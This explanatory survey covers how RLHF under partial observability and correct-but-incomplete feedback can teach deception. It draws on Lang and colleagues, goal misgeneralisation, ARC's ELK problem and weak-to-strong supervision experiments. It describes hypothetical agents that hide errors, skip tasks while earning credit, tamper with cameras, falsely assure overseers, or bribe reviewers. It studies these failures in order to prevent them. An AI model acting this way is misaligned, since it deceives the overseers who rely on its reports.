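A second example from Lang and colleagues shows the same problem. The agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a numerical library. It can do this quietly, logging only errors, or verbosely, with a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. A quiet success leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. When NumPy installs half the time and the verbose log carries a penalty of 1, the quiet installation is the best choice. But if the evaluator believes a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning a quiet success, RLHF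 teaches the agent to skip NumPy and get credit for it anyway. Below 30%, RLHF teaches verbose logging. It never teaches the quiet installation, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a quiet success with no risk of a visible error.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training small reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices and computing the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the settings they tried. These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they used no people or language models, so they can't show how often real training crosses such a threshold.

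### Correcting for what the evaluator couldn't see

The problem is partly that standard RLHF misinterprets the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues show that a learning algorithm given what the evaluator saw, and what they believed as a result, could sometimes recover the true return even if the evaluator never saw more of the work.

The NumPy example is such a case. A quiet success is worth 5 more than skipping NumPy. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning a quiet success, they value it 0.5 more than a known skip. A learner can infer the value of skipping from other logs that each have only one explanation. If it is also given the 10% probability, it can divide 0.5 by 0.1 to recover the difference of 5.

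This treatment doesn't work for the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages beforehand. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, their choices depend only on the average value of the two successes, which is 11. Each is in fact worth 11, but the evaluator would make the same choices if an honest success were worth 1 and a success with errors suppressed were worth 21. A learner that settled on those values would calculate an average of 8 for concealment and −1.5 for honesty. More comparisons wouldn't help, because both sets of values predict the same answer to every comparison.

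The general result uses some linear algebra. Treat the belief as a matrix **B**, which turns a list of true returns into a list of apparent returns. The comparisons reveal the apparent returns **B**·*G* up to a constant. Adding some change *D* to the true returns goes unnoticed if **B**·*D* = 0, and mathematicians call the set of all such changes the kernel of **B**. However, not every change is possible, since returns have to be sums of rewards for individual states. If Γ is the matrix that adds up those rewards, the possible returns form its image, im Γ. What the learner can't determine is the overlap:

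$$\text{ambiguity} = \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

When the overlap contains only zero, as in the NumPy example, the evaluator's choices determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, no learning algorithm can determine it from the comparisons alone. The algorithm also needs extra assumptions or a built-in tendency to prefer some answers. The requirement that returns be sums of rewards can remove a surprising amount of this ambiguity. In one constructed case, two states look identical to the evaluator, but the evaluator's choices still determine the value of each because the states tend to last for different lengths of time.

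Lang and colleagues compared a standard learner with one that was given the evaluator's belief, using two versions of each example. The standard learner chose a suboptimal policy in all four cases, while the belief-aware learner chose the best policy in three. The theory guaranteed that result only for the two NumPy versions. Both CUDA versions were ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the belief-aware learner's success in one of them to luck.

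Modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose two actions look the same to the evaluator and are equally good, while a third looks different and is better. Standard RLHF chooses the third. A learner that models the evaluator's beliefs can check only the average value of the two lookalikes, so it might infer that one is excellent and the other terrible, and then choose the supposedly excellent one.

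The learner also needs an accurate model of what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns, though how small depends on the case. In the NumPy example, if the evaluator's actual figure were 10% and the learner assumed 11%, it would infer a value of about 4.5 instead of 5, which is close enough. But if the actual figure were 1% and the learner assumed 2%, it would infer 2.5, half the true value.

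### Beliefs about features

A full belief matrix has an entry for every combination of observation and possible history. Nobody could write one down for an agent working on a large codebase, and no human evaluator holds beliefs that detailed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace the matrix with beliefs about features, the properties of the work the evaluator cares about. Each feature has an actual strength in what happened and a strength the evaluator believes it had.

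Suppose that a working program is worth 10 to the evaluator and a security vulnerability reduces that value by 30. The evaluator spots the vulnerability in one program and rates the program −20. In a second program, the evaluator misses an equally serious vulnerability and gives a rating of 10. A standard learner treats both ratings as accurate and may learn that vulnerabilities of the second kind are harmless. A learner with information about what the evaluator believed about each program can infer the reduction of 30 from the first rating and apply the same reduction to the second program, correctly valuing it at −20.

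The method works only if the evaluator notices the feature in at least some cases. If they never believed that any program had a vulnerability, their ratings would contain no information about how much they mind vulnerabilities. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* calls a belief model complete when the beliefs vary enough to determine the value of every feature.

It also relaxes the requirement that the belief model be exact. A model is enough if it "covers" the true one, meaning that a single linear translation turns its features into the evaluator's features, both for what actually happened and for what the evaluator believed happened. The covering model can use different features, and more of them. Standard RLHF doesn't meet this condition because it uses the same description for what happened and what the evaluator believed, as if the evaluator believed exactly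 what was true.

For a practical version, Lang and Forré suggest using features from inside a large pretrained model, which may already represent most of what people care about. Li and colleagues object that belief modelling needs belief states specified by hand, which don't carry over to open-ended tasks. That fairly describes the 2024 experiments. The proposal to use a pretrained model is meant to avoid this problem, but Lang and Forré did not test it, and the objection stands until someone does.

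### How much depends on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't actually make noisily rational choices. One reason, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), is that the assumption leaves out the limits of human reasoning, since a perfect chooser of this kind would need to estimate every reward perfectly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences can also be circular, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute stands out in each comparison. No list of returns, true or apparent, fits such choices. The same paper cites a proof that when raters have different preferences, no number of comparisons between two answers can reveal the mix of preferences among the raters.

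These objections weaken the remedy much more than the warning. The learner needs exact figures to turn choice frequencies into returns and then undo the effect of the evaluator's belief, but the warning needs only two outcomes that look the same and differ in value. Lang and colleagues give an example that doesn't assume noisy rationality and lets the evaluator answer comparisons in any way. Action *a* leads to one visible result, and action *b* always leads to another. Action *c* is the best of the three, and it usually leads to an outcome that looks just like *b*'s but occasionally leads to *a*'s. No pattern of answers makes *c* the clear winner. If the evaluator favours the look of *b*'s result, training selects *b* because it produces that look every time, and if the evaluator favours *a*'s result, training selects *a*.

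*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the constant in the choice formula so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. This could help with biases that a developer can recognise from the comparison itself. It is less promising when the evaluator lacks information. An evaluator who always prefers a log that omits a failure to one that reports it is consistent, so nothing in their choices shows that they are unreliable.

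The assumption that the evaluator's belief is known looks even weaker. In a study with human participants, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected the preferences they gave, and that simple interventions changed those beliefs. This evidence is indirect, because beliefs about what an agent can do are not quite the same as beliefs about what it did when the log doesn't show it. But if suspicion is as easy to change, a learner can't measure it once and rely on the result. In the CUDA example, a briefing that lowered raters' suspicion from 90% to 80% would be enough to make the reward favor concealment over honest reporting.

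The model also leaves out some ways evaluators go wrong. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from misprediction, in which the evaluator fails to foresee the consequences of the interaction. A shopper who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy can read the whole conversation and still not know whether the laptop will suit them.

In the theoretical model used by Lang and colleagues, what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, so the agent can't simply tell the evaluator that all went well. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist, but they set the case aside. Chat assistants and coding agents can ordinarily make such false reports, because much of what the evaluator reads is the AI's own account of its work.

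## Why correct feedback still leaves the choice open

The failures described so far all involve an evaluator that gets something wrong during training. Training only on questions that the evaluator can judge correctly removes the reward for mistakes. But the model could still learn either to avoid mistakes or to avoid detectable mistakes, because the two rules agree wherever the evaluator is right.

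Suppose the evaluator now labels all of the 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A model that always tells the truth matches all 1,000 labels, and so does a model that always predicts the evaluator's label. After training, both models answer 1,000 harder questions, 200 of which the evaluator would get wrong. If both models know all the answers, the first gets 1,000 right and the second gets 800. Their training scores were identical, and would have stayed identical with ten times as many questions of the original kind.

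A careful developer removes training questions that the evaluator would get wrong, but only those questions can distinguish the rule "avoid mistakes" from the rule "avoid detectable mistakes". Distinguishing them requires a correct label on such a question, and that label has to come from somewhere other than the evaluator's own judgement.

### An intended policy and an instrumental policy

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 study on learning from pairs of clips, described this problem in a 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagines a developer who trains one AI system both to make money and to answer questions about the world. The developer trains it to give the right answers to questions that people can answer reliably, and hopes it will then answer honestly about everything it has learned. If the system buys a stock because it has inferred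 that a merger is coming, it should mention the merger when asked, even though no human could have given that answer.

Christiano's "intended policy" is to answer honestly, to the best of the system's ability. The alternative, the "instrumental policy", gives good answers only because they lead to a low loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimise. On the training questions, the honest answer also has the lowest loss, so the two policies give the same answers. But when asked about the stock, a system with the instrumental policy might give whatever explanation a well-informed person would have found convincing.

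The simplest version of the instrumental policy is to predict what a human would say. Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem, because a system can learn to do well on the new one too. Christiano says that predictable errors in the labels, and the chance to reuse an existing ability to predict people, could make training favour the instrumental policy. But the ambiguity exists without either of them. He reports that many of the machine-learning researchers he had talked to who were optimistic about alignment expected capable models to generalise honestly. The training data fits their expectation and the alternative equally well, so it can't prove them wrong.

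### Goal misgeneralisation

The same ambiguity shows up in simple games, where it is easy to confirm that the feedback was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game where it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. The agent had been rewarded only for reaching the coin, but during training, running to the end of the level had earned the same reward.

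This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a model trained on correct feedback behaving in a new situation as if it had an unintended goal, even though it has the abilities it would need for the intended one. The feedback is correct but incomplete, because several goals fit it, whereas the robot hand's feedback rewarded the wrong thing. A "goal" here, like the two rules, only describes behaviour.

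Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown letters, such as *j* + *o* − 6, after asking the user for their values. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it would first ask "What's 6?" The dialogues were correct, but they fitted "ask at least one question before answering" as well as they fitted "ask for what you don't know".

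In practice, it can be hard to tell whether RLHF feedback was incomplete or wrong. InstructGPT once gave detailed tips in answer to a question about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model had trained mostly on innocent questions, where informative answers are also harmless, and had learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm. However, OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

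Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model whose unintended goal is the evaluator's approval. A company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, using programmers' comparisons of its work. The system learns to get people to click "merge" rather than to build the features they asked for. For a long time, the best way to get the click is to write useful code. Eventually the system becomes capable enough to steal money and bribe the programmers. Shah and colleagues call the details of this story quite implausible, but even without theft or bribery, the two goals lead to different behavior once the system can write faulty code that reviewers can't tell from sound code.

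When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. This fix works because the game's code detects when the agent touches the coin, wherever the coin is. The equivalent in RLHF would be a set of training questions that the evaluator gets wrong but that are labelled correctly. If the evaluator does the labelling, adding questions that it gets wrong makes the problem worse, because each one rewards the evaluator-relative rule.

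Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that training can leave the choice between two goals open even when they don't earn identical rewards. They call a situation distinguishing if an agent that pursues the unintended goal there can do badly by the intended one. Suppose that 1% of training situations are distinguishing, and that training accepts any policy within 1% of the best possible reward. A policy that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most that 1%, so training can still accept it. Training can fail in this way, but the CoinRun experiment, where 2% of distinguishing situations was enough to make a large difference, suggests that it often does better.

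Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose reducing goal misgeneralisation by repeatedly choosing training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. An agent with the wrong goal falls short mainly where that goal and the intended one call for different behaviour, so the method finds those situations without anyone having to know in advance what the wrong goal is. It made goal misgeneralisation less common in grid-world games. But it assumes that developers have a reliable reward in those situations, which an evaluator that can't judge the work doesn't provide.

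### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned Christiano's contrast into a well-defined research problem. Its example is an AI system that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some protect the diamond, but others might replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone.

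To predict the footage from a camera that the plan has tampered with, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. The information is therefore somewhere inside the system, and the problem is getting it out. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on cases they understand completely, so that all the labels are right. For example, they could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any attempt at tampering would be obvious on camera.

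Two very different reporters would get a perfect score on this training data:

- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for instance, this reporter finds the diamond among those points and says whether it is in the vault.
- The **human simulator** looks only at the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

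When a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. With a human simulator, the system would still favour plans that fool the camera, and each of these plans would also come with a false assurance that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues point out that a human mistake in the training labels would favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, would find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a new training method, still uses these two reporters to explain the problem.

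### Two repairs and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test a proposed training method by looking for a consistent scenario in which it would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the right information. One such scenario, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method, because they want one that works no matter what form the predictor's knowledge takes. Their counterexamples therefore show how a method could fail but give little indication of how often it would.

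One proposed repair gets better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator, who knows what happened, then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes the camera is working. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives a wrong answer and loses points, while the direct translator gets it right. The labels therefore distinguish the two reporters, just as randomly placed coins in CoinRun distinguished going to the coin from going to the end of the level.

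The counterexample is a better human simulator, one that imitates an observer who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses and notices that someone has used number 9. Such an observer could understand any trick a human operator could devise, so this simulator scores as well as the direct translator on the whole training set. Then the SmartVault system tampers with the camera by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows about. Even the most patient observer would see nothing wrong, so the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

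The repair still extends honest reporting to every trick that people can think of. AI assistants could extend it further by teaching the operator new science. But Christiano and colleagues think that training a network to predict footage might produce some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than any process that also has to explain that knowledge to people. In that case, the predictor would still use knowledge that the operator lacked, and the ambiguity would remain for whatever the operator didn't understand.

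Another repair would keep the labels unchanged and penalise a reporter for relying on later parts of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute what happens in the vault before it can compute what the camera will show. The direct translator needs only the earlier result, while the human simulator needs the finished footage. Suppose that a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips much later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because a rip would change what the viewer believes.

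(The penalty also has to count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the original inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.)

The counterexample involves a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may or may not be stolen. A reporter that is penalised for waiting can save time by answering as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty favours it. The reporter then reports that the diamond is safe before the predictor has worked out whether there is a theft.

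In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that could handle all the counterexamples it had found so far. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC doubted that better data alone would ever be enough and thought a successful method would probably have to use the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32, but it found a new counterexample to each of the main types of proposal.

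One of the winning ideas was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state has barely changed, as a human simulator's answers can. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera in a series of thefts, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. The direct translator reports a theft every time. The human simulator also reports a theft until the picture goes up too fast for any frame to show it being put in place, and then it answers that the diamond is safe. But a predictor might store its information as something like sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

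The problem may still be solvable. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists even by his team's strict standard, and ARC acknowledged that situations like those in its counterexamples might never come up in practice.

### Truthful, honest, or simulating the evaluator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaced this case-by-case argument with theorems. It describes training with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how facts about the world, the agent's decisions and the reward depend on one another. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent knows the fact when it decides, and an arrow from a fact to the reward means that the reward depends directly on the fact. Developers can't make the reward depend directly on a fact they can't observe, so the diagram can't have an arrow from that fact to the reward.

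In the main example, an agent predicts whether snippets of code are correct. For each snippet, *Y* is the truth, *D* is the agent's answer and *E* is a human engineer's verdict. The reward is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 if it doesn't, so the truth can affect the reward only through the engineer. On the training snippets, the engineer can always tell whether the code is correct. Later, the agent evaluates adversarial snippets with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

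Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts. An answer *y* is honest if the agent's own model of the world, which they call *A*, makes it at least as probable as any other answer ŷ, given what the agent has observed:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time will occasionally make a wrong offside call in good faith. But if an agent's observations settle the question and its model of the world is accurate enough, its honest answer is always true. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to teach honesty.

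An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable. It is the human simulator again, except that the evaluator can be a program or another AI system. In the code example, an honest agent that can spot the subtle faults differs from an evaluation simulator on only one kind of snippet:

| Snippet | Appears in training | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
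|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound code | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| code with an obvious fault | yes | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| code with a subtle fault | no | correct | incorrect | correct |

### When the evaluator's mistakes are learnable

The first theorem covers an evaluator that does make mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues call the mistakes learnable if, for some training question, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth:

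$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \text{observations})$$

They prove that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and simulates the evaluator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible expected reward under every condition considered, in this case the training conditions. To see why, suppose the engineer approves any code with thorough comments, and the agent sees a fault in a well-commented snippet. Answering "correct" earns a reward of 1 and "incorrect" earns 0. An agent that answers "incorrect" gives up reward, so it isn't robustly capable.

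When the agent knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, this condition is the same as the one-half threshold from the earlier 1,000-question calculation, so rare random slips don't count as learnable.

The theorem is weaker than the word "every" suggests, because a robustly capable agent has to be perfect. If the engineer makes a learnable mistake on one snippet in a thousand, an honest agent loses only 0.1% of the reward, and real training could easily stop at such an agent. The proof also covers only the training conditions. An agent that tells the truth about all code except well-commented code would earn the full reward too, and the proof doesn't rule it out. Such an agent has learned one of the engineer's mistakes, but in a new kind of program it might still report a subtle fault that the engineer would have missed.

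### When the evaluator is perfect in training

The second theorem covers the case where every training label is right. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but would make some under other conditions, and the training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

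To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two ways of scoring an answer. One gives a point for the answer most likely to be true, and the other gives a point for matching the evaluator. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is best under both rules. An agent that matches the evaluator perfectly under all conditions therefore also earns the full reward for truth in training, so it counts as robustly capable, and an indifferent method may produce it. When this agent judges code with a subtle fault, it gives the engineer's wrong verdict. This is goal misgeneralisation in which the unintended goal is to agree with the evaluator.

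The theorem rules out certainty that the method will produce an honest agent, but it doesn't give the probability that it will. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem would apply even to a method that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000, as long as the developers couldn't rule out a dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues had already seen that the two reporters would have the same loss. The theorem's main contribution is to show that a guarantee of honesty would need some reason to think that the training method won't choose the simulator.

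The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no method that gives feedback only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. Such a method can still favour one of two agents that earn the same reward, because one may be much easier for gradient descent to find. Shah and colleagues expect that this will usually make one agent's goal much more likely than the other's.

Langosco and colleagues trained a simple agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The rules "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit this training equally well. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

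Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, trained some of them on a second goal after the first, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in unfamiliar combinations. Nothing in the training required agents to choose consistently across these pairs. Yet when Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent, in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Values an agent learned in the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second goal didn't involve them. With a larger set of agents, Brown and Young could predict the preferences fairly well from the training history alone.

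Training can strongly favour one goal even when the reward doesn't, but which goal it favours depends on the set-up. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, while the agent that preferred the yellow gem relied on colour. Knowing that a training method favours one goal can therefore reassure developers only if they also know which goal it favours.

The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that when the developers ask about the diamond, the agent has a matching variable for it. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets aside what ARC calls ontology mismatch, where the AI system's concepts don't line up with human ones. ARC regards this as a central part of the problem. A predictor might forecast the footage perfectly using concepts that have no simple translation into "diamond" or "stolen". It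 isn't clear what the paper's definition of an honest answer would require of such a system, since its model may have no variable that the question refers to.

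## What tips training towards one rule or the other

When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns depends on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find some rules rather than others. The impossibility theorems don't show which rule this bias favours.

One rough way to compare the rules is to count the bits of information that training would have to add to a pretrained model before it followed each one. Call these amounts *K*_I for the intended rule and *K*_E for the evaluator-relative rule, and suppose that every extra bit halves a rule's chances. Suppose also that the data contains *m* predictable errors, which fit only the evaluator-relative rule, and that a label departs from whichever rule is correct with a small probability ε. The odds are then

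$$\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{evaluator-relative})} = 2^{K_E - K_I} \times \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{m}$$

If the labels contain no predictable errors, only the first factor matters, and a 100-bit simplicity advantage would make the intended rule overwhelmingly likely. But with ε at 1%, each predictable error divides the intended rule's odds by 99, so 16 of them would make the evaluator-relative rule more likely despite that advantage. Gradient descent doesn't literally weigh rules like this, and nobody knows the size of the simplicity advantage or the number of predictable errors for a real model. The formula still helps separate arguments about simplicity from arguments about errors.

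### Reasons to expect the intended rule

A model that performs a task well has often already worked out the facts people would want to ask about. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that the most natural way for the SmartVault's reporter to answer questions was to translate that understanding directly into human language. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a language model that can write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked, so training only has to draw that knowledge out. Drawing it out should be easier if the model got its knowledge from text, because the knowledge is already tied to human words.

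Truth is also the same standard on every topic, while an evaluator's blind spots vary. Suppose a model has to write a median function that passes five tests, all on odd-length lists. If it follows the intended rule, it needs to know what a median is. If it deliberately exploits the tests, it also needs to know which lists they leave out. On this view, the evaluator-relative rule is longer because it is the intended rule plus a list of exceptions.

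Sceptics answer that a model with a good general understanding of people doesn't need a list of the mistakes raters miss. They think it can work out what a rater would overlook on a new topic, just as it works out what a character in a story would fail to notice.

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes training models on questions that people can check and testing whether they stay honest on questions that people can't. In the comments, a sceptic put the chance of a negative result above 80%, while Christiano suggested adding checks that a model's answers are plausible and agree with one another. If a model describes the tone of a foreign text, for example, its description has to fit what it says about the individual sentences. Each check rules out some bad ways of answering, and Christiano thought telling the truth might be the easiest way to pass all of them.

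The commenter replied that completely honest answers would pass such checks, but so would coherent answers that are often inaccurate, and anything in between. The commenter added that earlier projects that trained for plausibility had produced plausible mistakes. Christiano answered that those projects had barely tried to check for consistency, and the commenter agreed that nobody had really tried.

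Consistency checks should work well against a model that makes up each answer separately, but they look much weaker against a human simulator, because its answers all describe the world as a person would see it and so tend to agree with each other.

### Reasons to expect the evaluator-relative rule

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano points out that a model may need to predict people for its main task. For example, a trading system that forecasts how investors will react to news already has some representation of what people believe. It could answer questions by using the same machinery to predict what its evaluator believes, whereas answering honestly might require new machinery to put its own conclusions into words.

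This argument is weaker for language models, which learn to predict people and to describe the world from the same text. In his discussion with the commenter, Christiano thought GPT-3's pretraining was fairly likely to favour the truth enough for consistency checks to work without any training on correct answers, but he was considerably more sceptical about other domains. A model can also learn how people think in general without learning what a particular set of raters will miss.

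Translating a model's concepts into human ones can produce wrong answers even if the model never tries to predict the evaluator. A follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, considers an AI system whose concepts differ from human ones. The simplest way to translate might be to generate what a camera would show, then infer what situation, in human terms, could have produced that footage. In the robot hand example, the system may represent the exact positions of the hand and the object, but when it converts them into a picture and finds a human description that fits, it gets "the hand is holding the object". The human simulator gives the same wrong answer, but this system reaches it without representing a rater.

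Burns and colleagues have a little evidence that translation can be simple. They took two image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and trained a linear layer on each to turn the model's internal features into the names of objects. The labels came from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The better of the two resulting classifiers was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% when the layer learned from correct labels. So a simple translation learned from flawed labels was more accurate than the labels themselves. But types of object are about the easiest human concepts to find in a picture, and "someone has tampered with this camera" could be far harder to translate.

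The third reason is predictable errors. As the formula shows, fairly few of them could outweigh a large advantage in simplicity. Removing them from the data helps, but it doesn't affect the arguments about reuse and translation.

A more capable model knows more about both the world and its evaluators, so making models more capable doesn't obviously favour either rule. Which rule it favours is largely an empirical question.

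### Small models supervising large ones

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to study people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, but had no such systems to study. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. The experiment had these steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, and have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
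2. Train a much larger model on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, or two thirds. This fraction would be zero if the student copied its supervisor perfectly, and 1 if the wrong labels had done no harm.

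The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, converted to yes-or-no questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student, by rewarding confidence |
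| Chess puzzles, choosing the first move | near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some similar-sized pairs | higher recovery, especially for large students, by training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | about 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points more, by first training on the text of the answers without the preferences |

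The confidence method adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being sure of its own answer, even when the supervisor's label disagrees. For the largest students, this term eventually had three times the weight of the supervisor's labels. This works if the student's initial answers are usually right. The method also relied on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which is easy in a benchmark but harder in most real work.

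The weakest result was on predicting preferences, the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" labels for that task were also human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have become very good at predicting what raters prefer, including any mistakes they shared. A high score wouldn't show that the student had learned to avoid mistakes.

The measure also wrongly credits training with what the student could already do. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training, but could still get a positive score by outperforming the supervisor.

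### Which errors the students copied

Burns and colleagues also measured how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor. A student that always answers correctly agrees with its supervisor exactly when the supervisor is right, so a rate of agreement higher than the supervisor's accuracy means the student is copying errors. Ordinary students often exceeded that rate noticeably.

A student can be much more accurate than its supervisor overall and still learn a good share of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the student gets 57 of those 60 right and 23 of the other 40. The student's accuracy is 80%, but it has copied 17 of the supervisor's 40 errors. Together with the 57 questions both get right, this means they agree on 74 questions.

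The student copied its supervisor more as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap when they stopped training at the best moment than when they trained to the end. Finding that moment required correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. They note that with unlimited data, this kind of training should teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

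Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. The supervisors in their experiments were small language models, which the students had never been trained to predict and seemed to have difficulty predicting. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may imitate human errors much more easily.

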